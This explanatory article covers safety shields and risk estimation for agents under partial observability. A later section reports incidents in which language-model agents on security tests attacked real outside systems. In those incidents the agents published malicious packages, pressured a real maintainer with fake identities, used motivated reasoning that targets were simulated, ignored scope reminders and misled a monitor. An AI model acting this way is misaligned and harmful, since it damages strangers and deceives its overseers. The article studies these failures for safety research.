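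| Boat's square in row B | Steer left | Steer straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | rock | rock | gap |
| Middle | rock | gap | rock |
| Right | gap | rock | rock |

Each square has one safe action, but no action is safe for two squares at once. Of the seven possible supports in row B, only {left}, {middle} and {right} are in the winning region.

Finally, the shield allows an action only if every support that might follow it is in the winning region. In row A it removes "straight", because {middle, right} is outside the region. As with the car in fog, the boat could escape from either square if the agent knew which one the boat was in. The shield allows "left" and "right", but the agent must then steer the opposite way.

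Better observations make a shield less restrictive. If the agent could hear a bell only in the right-hand square of row B, steering straight would lead to either {middle} or {right}, and both are in the winning region. The shield would then allow all three actions.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) gives an example in which the shield's decision depends on history. Three corridor squares in a maze look identical. The goal lies south of the middle one, and danger lies south of the other two. An agent that doesn't know which corridor it is in has to go north, where the junctions look different. Once it is back in the middle corridor, it can safely go south, although it receives the same observation as before.

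### What the designer has to know

The river calculation did not use the probability that the eddy pushes the boat. The boat must never hit a rock, so a push onto one breaks the rule whether it happens on one trip in a thousand or one in two. Junges and colleagues state the general result that if a belief is winning, so is every other belief with the same support. This helps designers, who often know which events are possible before they know how likely they are.

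Shields need a complete list of possible transitions, because a single omission can make a shield force a crash. Suppose that when the agent steers left from row A, a gust can leave the boat in the middle of row B, but the designer's list omits this transition. The shield allows "left", records the support as {left}, and then allows only "right". If the gust has left the boat in the middle, steering right puts it on the rocks. Steering straight would have saved it, but the shield blocks that action.

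The agent couldn't detect this error in time from its observations, because the squares look alike. In other environments, the agent might receive an observation that no state on its list could produce. The support would then be empty, which proves that the model is wrong but doesn't help the agent choose its next action.

Extra transitions in a shield's model do less harm than missing ones. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that a shield for a pure avoidance rule stays valid if its model contains every real transition, even if the model also contains some that never occur. (One sentence in their paper reverses this condition, but the theorem states it correctly.) The extra transitions only make the shield stricter. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly,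 because the shield might otherwise allow actions that depend on a route that doesn't exist.

A designer who included every physically possible event, such as all the brakes failing at once, might find that the winning region was empty. Leaving out rare events weakens the guarantee, but the loss is easy to bound. If the omitted transitions have a total probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per step, the chance that one occurs in 1,000 steps is at most 1%, so the run stays safe with a probability of at least 99%. The designer therefore needs to consider probabilities when choosing which transitions to include, even though the shield itself ignores them.

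### Shields during and after training

Carr and colleagues combined shields with reinforcement learning in six tasks, all set in small grids.

| Task | What the agent has to do | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps without knowing where it starts or how far each move takes it | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Drive a rover to the far corner without hitting an obstacle or emptying its battery | 270 | 6 s |
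| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches it | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Reach a goal while keeping away from patrolling robots | 5,976 | 167 s |

The experiments used five learning methods: REINFORCE (a policy-gradient method that learns from whole episodes), PPO, two versions of deep Q-learning, and a version of SAC (an actor-critic method) with recurrent memory. The main results are for REINFORCE, trained for 5,000 episodes per task.

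| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

According to the original caption, these figures are "violations per episode", and an episode can contain at most one violation. They must therefore be counts of episodes with a violation, out of 5,000 and averaged over the six tasks. Without a shield, the agent broke the safety rule in 63% of its training episodes. If the last column also covers 5,000 episodes, the trained agent still broke it in 20% of them.

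Carr and colleagues removed the shield gradually by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0 during training. The agent could then sometimes take a forbidden action and receive the penalty, while the shield still blocked most of its mistakes. An agent that loses its shield suddenly has had no reason to learn which actions to avoid. The robots that trained with a velocity filter and then lost it had the same problem. Five violations in 5,000 episodes is a low rate but not a guarantee of safety, although the paper's abstract describes agents as remaining safe after the shield is gone.

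The experiments also tested whether knowing the belief support is enough without a shield. Unshielded agents that received the support as an extra input usually learned faster than agents with only the latest observation. They still took unsafe actions, because the support describes where the agent might be, not what its next action might do. In Obstacle, one unshielded agent received the observation, the support and the list of actions a shield would have allowed. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

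In one example from the same task, the agent knew which squares it might be in and still chose badly. Its value estimates, averaged over those squares, were 784 for going south and 733 for going west. It went south, although this was dangerous from some of the squares, and after a second move south it fell into a trap with a penalty of 1,000.

When Carr and colleagues let REINFORCE see the full state, it quickly found the optimal policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Most of the difficulty in these tasks therefore came from partial observation. But even if an agent without a shield eventually learns an optimal policy, it still has to discover dangers by running into them along the way.

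A shield can speed up learning by preventing crashes, which end an episode before the agent has found the goal. In Obstacle, an agent choosing random actions crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps on average. Most of the findings held for the other learning methods, although the two versions of deep Q-learning had trouble finding the best policy even with a shield.

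Shielding sometimes lowered reward. In Refuel, the shield makes the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of power. With very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached its goal, while an unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. This disadvantage faded as episodes became longer.

The shield guarantees that the agent will eventually reach the goal if it keeps trying every allowed action, but sets no limit on how long this takes. In Evade, a random policy reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and only 8% with one. The shield barely improved the trained agent's reward in that task. The actions the shield removed rarely caused a collision, and the agent usually had an equally good alternative or could scan the grid to narrow down the robot's position.

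### Which safety questions a computer can answer

All these tasks were small. For larger ones, the difficulty depends heavily on what the designer asks for. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) and *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) give the following results.

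| Question about a POMDP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the agent have any chance of reaching a goal? | Easy (a search for a path) |
| Can it avoid unsafe states for ever with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it reach a goal with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does it have any chance of avoiding unsafe states for ever? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it ensure, with probability 1, that it enters unsafe states only finitely often? | Undecidable in general, EXPTIME-complete for agents with finite memory |
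| Can it avoid unsafe states for ever with a probability of at least 99%? | Undecidable |

An EXPTIME-complete problem has an algorithm that always gives the right answer, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. No algorithm always gives the right answer to an undecidable problem, however long it runs.

Certainty is easier to check than a 99% probability because a computer needs only the supports of the agent's beliefs, and there are finitely many supports. A numerical threshold depends on the exact beliefs, of which there are infinitely many, and small probabilities can add up over an unlimited number of steps.

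Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. No algorithm can always tell whether an agent's best chance of reaching a goal is at least 99% or at most 1%, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. Restricting the agent to finite memory doesn't help. A designer can make numerical questions decidable by fixing the number of steps, because there are then only finitely many histories to consider, but the computation may still be enormous.

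Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger also prove that if an agent has any chance of staying safe forever, it must be able to reach a state from which it can stay safe with certainty. Otherwise it would always face some minimum risk, which would make failure certain in the long run. The agent may be unable to tell whether it has reached such a state.

Even the decidable questions can involve a huge number of supports. A set of n states that look alike has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, so three squares in the river give 7 and 50 squares would give about 10¹⁵. A version of Rocks that Junges and colleagues studied has only 816 states but about 8 × 10²⁵ supports.

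They avoid listing the supports one by one. Their method first looks for a simple policy that ignores history and wins from some supports. It adds these supports to the winning region and then treats reaching any of them as a success, which makes it easier to find winning policies for other supports. Every region it produces is safe to use, though it may not be the largest possible. The method needs to store only the largest supports, because if the agent can stay safe without knowing which of five states it is in, it can also stay safe when it has narrowed them down to two.

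This method finished all 12 test problems in less than 13 minutes each, including the one with 816 states. A standard tool that worked with the full set of supports finished only three of them within its limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

### Dividing the problem into parts

Dividing the environment also limits the number of supports. A single problem with 30 look-alike squares has about a billion supports, but splitting it into three separate problems of 10 squares leaves 1,023 in each.

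In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) apply this idea to a planner, which simulates many possible futures before each move instead of learning a policy. They divide a building into rooms and first find the winning region for the room that contains the goal. The safe entrances to that room then become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and they repeat the calculation backwards through the building.

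In three problems, computing a single shield for the whole environment exceeded the one-hour limit, but the room-by-room method succeeded. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Problem | No shield | Shield checks only the next move | Shield also checks simulated moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel, 1,081 states | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, about 37,000 states | 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 1.2 million states | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

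The unshielded planner entered unsafe states in all three cases, an average of 192 times per run in Refuel, while the shielded versions never did. When the shield checked only the next move, returns were poor because the planner still simulated later moves that the shield would forbid, so it chose first moves based on routes it could never complete. Checking the simulated moves as well fixed this in two of the three cases, but in the largest one the return was still about half that of the unshielded planner.

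Dividing the environment can also hide a safe route. In one example, the robot stands just inside a room, and dangers block every direct way forward. Each move may carry it one square or two. The robot can safely go back and forth through the doorway until a two-square slide takes it past the difficult spot. A calculation for the whole building finds this plan, but the room-by-room method misses it because it can't count either side of the doorway as safe until it has established that the other side is.

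Sheng and colleagues' planner approximates the belief with a sample of possible states, so its shield may overlook an unlikely state. A state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from 10,000 independent samples. The shield then has the same weakness as a shield whose model is missing a transition.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) extends the idea to learning agents. The method computes a separate shield for each part of the environment and allows an action only if every shield allows it. For the version of Obstacle with 257 states, this reduced the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. It also worked for several problems in which a single shield exceeded the time limit of about 28 hours.

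They describe these problems as two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. The largest listed gain in the number of states is about fivefold, in Intercept, where a single shield was feasible for 9,690 states and the divided one for 49,235. One larger problem has no listed size because even building the full model took too long.

Neither kind of shield allowed any violations. During training, agents with the divided shield completed the task in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for a single shield and 25% for no shield. After training, both shielded agents succeeded in 95% of runs and the unshielded one in 40%. The violation counts for agents without a shield (3,153 and 1,023) are identical to those in the 2022 study, even though this study used four tasks instead of six, so they may not be new measurements.

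### Learning how risky each action is

Nobody can write down every possible transition in a human body or a busy street. The alternative is to learn from experience how risky each action is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, present a method that works without a belief or a list of transitions. At each step, the controller does the following:

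1. It summarizes its most recent observations and actions. In the main test, this window covers eight steps.
2. For each available action a, it estimates the probability ρ(a) of a safety violation in the near future.
3. It evaluates each action with five separately trained critics and combines the highest and lowest of their estimates: Q(a) = (1 − ρ(a)) × Q_highest(a) + ρ(a) × Q_lowest(a).
4. It discards every action with a risk above 0.25 and takes the remaining action with the highest Q. If no action is left, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

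Training also subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the estimated risk.

Suppose a large dose of insulin has a risk of 0.2 and value estimates between 2 and 10, while a small dose has a risk of 0.05 and estimates between 6 and 8. The large dose scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and the small dose scores 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.9, so the controller picks the large dose. Any action that passes the filter has a risk of at most 0.25, so the highest of its five estimates gets at least 75% of the weight. As in Q-learning, the highest estimate is often too high, so the rule can favour the actions for which the critics' estimates differ most.

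Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The controller read a glucose sensor and chose an insulin dose every three minutes, with no information about meals. After a month of training, the test lasted 14 days for ten patients in each age group. The table gives the percentage of time that glucose was within, below and above the target range (70–180 mg/dL).

| Patients | Controller | In range | Too low | Too high |
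|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 |
| Adults | PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 |
| Adults | Planning with beliefs | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Adolescents | Risk gating | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Adolescents | PPO | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Adolescents | Planning with beliefs | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |

Risk gating kept glucose in range for longer than any other method tested, and took about a tenth of the computing time of planning with beliefs. But adults spent about 60 minutes a day with low glucose, compared with 32 minutes under PPO, which has no special safety mechanism. Low glucose is more immediately dangerous than high glucose because it can make a patient lose consciousness. Adolescents had low glucose for more than two and a half hours a day even with risk gating. Time in range also varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for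 adults, more than the difference between the methods.

In 98% of steps, the predicted risk and the risk calculated afterwards were on the same side of the 0.25 threshold. Both figures use the controller's own formula for risk, once with the predicted glucose and once with the actual reading, so their agreement doesn't test the formula itself. The predicted risk was above the threshold in 47.6% of steps. If this figure refers to the doses the controller actually gave, then no dose passed the filter in almost half of the steps, and the controller used its fallback rule.

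In two simulated navigation tasks, the method again reduced harm, but not enough to meet the customary cost limit of 25. It lowered PPO's average cost from 110 to 37 in one task and from 278 to 106 in the other, while keeping a little less than half of the reward. One competing method had a cost of only 6 in the first task, but its average reward was negative.

Liu and colleagues bound the error in the estimated values but not the number of violations, and their bound holds only under strong assumptions. One is that, with enough data, a risk estimate based on recent history approaches the true risk given the full history. This can't be true if the recent history leaves out something important, such as a sign the agent saw earlier that showed which bridge was rotten.

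A risk estimate that covers only a short period ahead can also warn too late to prevent an accident. For the car that braked too late, a predictor trained to detect collisions within one second would have given a warning only when the car could no longer stop.

Another approach is to train the agent inside a learned world model, which predicts the agent's next observation, reward and cost. *PIGDreamer* (2025) trains such a model with privileged information. In the driving example, a simulator could supply the position of the child behind the parked truck during training, which would help the model learn to expect a child there when only the truck is visible. Even an accurate world model doesn't provide a complete list of possible transitions, so it can't support a shield's guarantee.

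An agent can also be more cautious the less it has seen. A common method counts how often each action has led to each outcome and turns the counts into a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single estimate. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, safe and unsafe, and the agent starts with one imaginary observation of each. After 20 safe trials, its average estimate of the risk is 1/22, or 4.5%, but it can be 95% sure only that the risk is below about 13%. It would need 298 safe trials in total to be 95% sure that the risk is below 1%. A cautious agent acts on this upper bound instead of the average, and becomes less cautious as safe trials accumulate.

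Partial observation undermines this method, because the agent doesn't know which state each count belongs to. If it keeps counts for each observation, it averages over states that look alike. In the fog where a lorry is ahead in 90% of cases, 10,000 trials would make the agent almost certain that braking has a 10% risk, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. More data removes the agent's caution, but the agent still doesn't know where the lorry is. Another problem is that the agent assigns zero probability to outcomes the designer left off the list.

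### When no action is safe

A shield can also block every action, for instance when it combines separate shields for separate dangers. In the fog, a shield designed only for the lorry ahead allows only braking, while one designed only for the lorry behind allows only driving on, so no action satisfies both. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that an agent following their combined shield will never enter an unsafe state, but they do not prove that the shield always allows at least one action.

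A single shield has the same problem if the agent starts outside the winning region. On the river, suppose gusts leave the boat in the middle of row B 1% of the time when the agent steers left and 5% of the time when it steers right, and the eddy pushes the boat to the right half of the time when the agent steers straight. Each action might now lead to a support with two squares, so the shield rejects all three, even though their risks range from 1% to 50%.

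Since the boat can't wait, the agent needs a fallback that uses probabilities, such as taking the action with the lowest estimated risk. With that rule, the agent would steer left and then right, and would hit the rocks on 1% of trips.

The designer could instead add the bell in the right-hand square. Steering right then leads to {right} if the agent hears the bell or {middle} if it doesn't, and both are in the winning region. The same is true of steering straight. After steering left, the agent still can't tell which of two silent squares it is in, so the shield now removes only that action, which was the least risky one without the bell.

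## Language-model agents that misjudge whether their environment is real

A language-model agent works on a computer by writing text, some of it reasoning and some of it commands to tools such as a web browser. Its observations are its instructions and whatever the tools return. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, often in simulated environments.

When someone asks a language-model agent to break into a computer as a security exercise, the agent cannot directly observe whether the computer is real or simulated, or whether it is in scope, meaning part of the exercise. These two facts determine whether the attack does harm. A simulated computer and a stranger's real one may return the same text.

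Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 if the target is simulated and −20 if it is real and belongs to a stranger, the same rewards as for the rover on sound and weak ice. The agent should attack only if the probability that the target is real is below about 4.8%. It can go wrong by underestimating this probability, which is a false belief, or by giving too little weight to the harm, which is a kind of indifference. An observer who sees only the attack cannot tell which error caused it.

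### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. The four incidents together involved four models and seven runs.

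Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's computers. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

| Model | Runs | What happened | How the model described its target |
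|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its assigned target and broke into an unrelated system | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
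| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable, could not end the task and broke into an unrelated system | Part of the exercise |

### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In its report of 30 July, Anthropic judged that the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had given the models false information, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as a simulation.

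A false prompt can justify an agent's initial belief that it is in a simulation, but the agent should still update that belief as evidence comes in. For example, an agent might put the chance of real internet access at 1% because of its prompt. If it then sees three independent clues, each five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds rise from 1:99 to 125:99, and real access becomes more likely than not. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, most of them on the real internet, and kept writing that it was in a simulation.

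By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its assessment and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning (reading evidence in ways that justify the model's actions) and recklessness (a willingness to pursue the task even when this could do harm). It also said that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

One test compared how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence during the run with how separate copies of the model interpreted it in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the tool outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model often didn't mention the matter. The copies also lacked the misleading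 prompt, but a prior belief should affect how much evidence the agent needs to change its mind, not whether it counts each piece of evidence for or against the system being real.

Mythos 5 could explain away almost any evidence that its environment was real by supposing that the simulation was very elaborate. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same observations as the real one, so nothing the agent sees could show which one it is in. Yet the model took realistic details, such as security scanners installing its package, as further signs of a simulation.

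Its answers to questions were also inconsistent. It first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when a researcher asked why it was going ahead. With the rewards in the example above, 5% is slightly too high to justify the attack, but 2% is low enough. When the model admitted that harm was possible and then had to explain why it was continuing, it reverted to certainty that everything was simulated in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read the answer (27% against 13%).

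Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. The tool can invent explanations, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

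### Changing the evidence and replaying the run

Anthropic tested the cause of the behaviour more directly by restarting the models from chosen points in the records of their runs, changing what they had just observed and letting them continue. If missing information caused an attack, clearer information should prevent it.

For Mythos 5, one of these points came just before it committed to publishing the package. When signs of the real internet were added there, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went on to act outside its sandbox, the closed area meant to contain it, in about 45% of replays, the same share as without them.

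With a stronger edit, in which a tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan. In 22% of these replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

Mythos 5 therefore gave some weight to whether its target was real. But an agent that stops only when it is certain the target is real gives very little weight to harm. If it would continue at even odds, for example, it must give less weight to harming a stranger than to finishing the task, so correcting its probability estimates would not be enough to make it safe.

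Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company in 89% of answers, but it also described itself as authorized in 75%. The replays show which of these two judgments affected its behaviour.

| Evidence added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
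| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Missing information about authorization explains much of this behaviour. But Opus 4.7 made little effort to get it, and questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of unedited replays. When researchers asked who had authorized the attack and whether this covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. It could have reached the right answer by asking itself the same questions.

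The internal research model ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before it wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, its newest, stopped when it recognized a real company. But in replays from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but if the chances are not independent, it might never stop.

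Letting the model quit safely made a large difference. After Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it quit within four turns in every replay that started when its target disappeared. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit this way during its incident, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times and kept attacking other systems between attempts.

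These replays are limited because the model's earlier steps stay in its history, which may make it more likely to continue, and because another model has to simulate the tool outputs. Comparisons between edited and unedited replays are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### Losing track during a long run

Whether the internet was real did not change during the Mythos 5 run, so once the model had established this yes-or-no fact, it only needed to remember it. Anthropic measured how well the model remembered by stopping the record at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

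Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the plan, it acknowledged a possible real effect in about 88% of answers. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. It fell even though the model had received more evidence for this possibility in the meantime.

The software summarized the model's history twice during the run. After the second summary, the share of answers acknowledging a possible real effect jumped from near zero to about 40%. Summarizing the history would not by itself change a correctly computed belief.

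Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task, but this reminder also lost its effect quickly.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the model's history three turns later, so a longer memory would not have helped. Anthropic suspects that the model's tendency to continue what it has just been doing can outweigh an earlier instruction.

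### An incident in which internet access was intended

The same model also attacked outsiders in a test where agents were deliberately given internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran this security exercise in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 Mythos 5 runs, nine of which involved such actions.

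In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 could not observe whether the maintainer was an uninvolved person or a character in the exercise.

The exercise itself was flawed. In some runs, a prompt error led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the intended scope. The instructions also did not forbid deceiving people. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so an impossible task does not fully explain the misbehavior.

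Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run in a simulation. They started from the summary of the model's earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays.

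These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement was enough to stop Mythos 5's original plan. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output and followed the model for a few turns, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary and let the run continue for up to 50 turns. They also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.

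The original summary misled the model by using words such as "persona" for real people, which presented a guess from earlier in the run as an established fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones before their experiments, but the attacks continued.

They also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. If an agent starts with even odds and treats each of five such neutral facts as twice as likely in a simulation, it will end up 97% sure that it is in one.

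All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the environment was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Random mistakes would have supported either conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore describe this as likely "motivated reasoning", probably motivated by completing the task. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability does not explain them.

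Other models also attacked after saying that this would harm a real person, although this result depends on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was still a clear gap between what Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 said and what they did.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and UK AISI is sharing its records with METR for a separate review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also from METR, examines a different matter and relies solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, so it is not an independent check on what happened in the incidents.

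### How often models repeat the behaviour in simulations

Both organisations built simulated exercises to test more models. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (UK AISI) |
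|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |

Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the two newer Claude models in both tests. How often the newer models misbehave depends heavily on the test. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions as misbehavior, and its automated tester tried to provoke them.

Before every severely harmful action in Anthropic's test, the model had written, correctly, that the systems or people involved were fake. An agent that attacks only simulated targets harms nobody, so these rates do not show how often the newer models would attack real ones. Mythos 5 is more worrying because it wrote the same thing on the real internet. False claims of this kind may also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that its models showed signs of thinking they were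 in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use.

Models may also behave well because they recognize that their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs in the UK AISI study, while the newer Claude models considered it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of runs that its tool outputs were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network.

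### What training contributed

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms, such as arguments that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. For other recent models, the rate fell or stayed roughly level. Reinforcement learning as a whole therefore does not seem to have rewarded this reasoning.

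Training may still have contributed to the incident. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated each time, so training gave it no experience of being wrong about this. Anthropic is unsure how closely these mild forms of the behavior relate to the incident.

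Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They had no access to the training process, so their evidence is indirect. Anthropic's falling rates are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which the bias grows during training.

There is better evidence that training a model to accept failure reduces the bias. Anthropic had built training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a larger set of these tasks. This copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the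 released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

The final version also received a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Such a penalty might discourage an agent from checking whether a target is in scope, but Anthropic's comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

### Monitors that trust the agent's account

An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews records after a run, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left the instructions, commands and tool outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Reading an agent's reasoning can still help, however. The same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not written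 about the harm.

A control that blocks actions directly, like a shield, does not have to rely on the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught attempts to leave the sandbox in these records. An existing filter for its coding product did less well, and would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because the research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the filter's instructions allowed.

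Cutting off internet access doesn't depend on the agent judging correctly whether its environment is real. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on this access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its tests.
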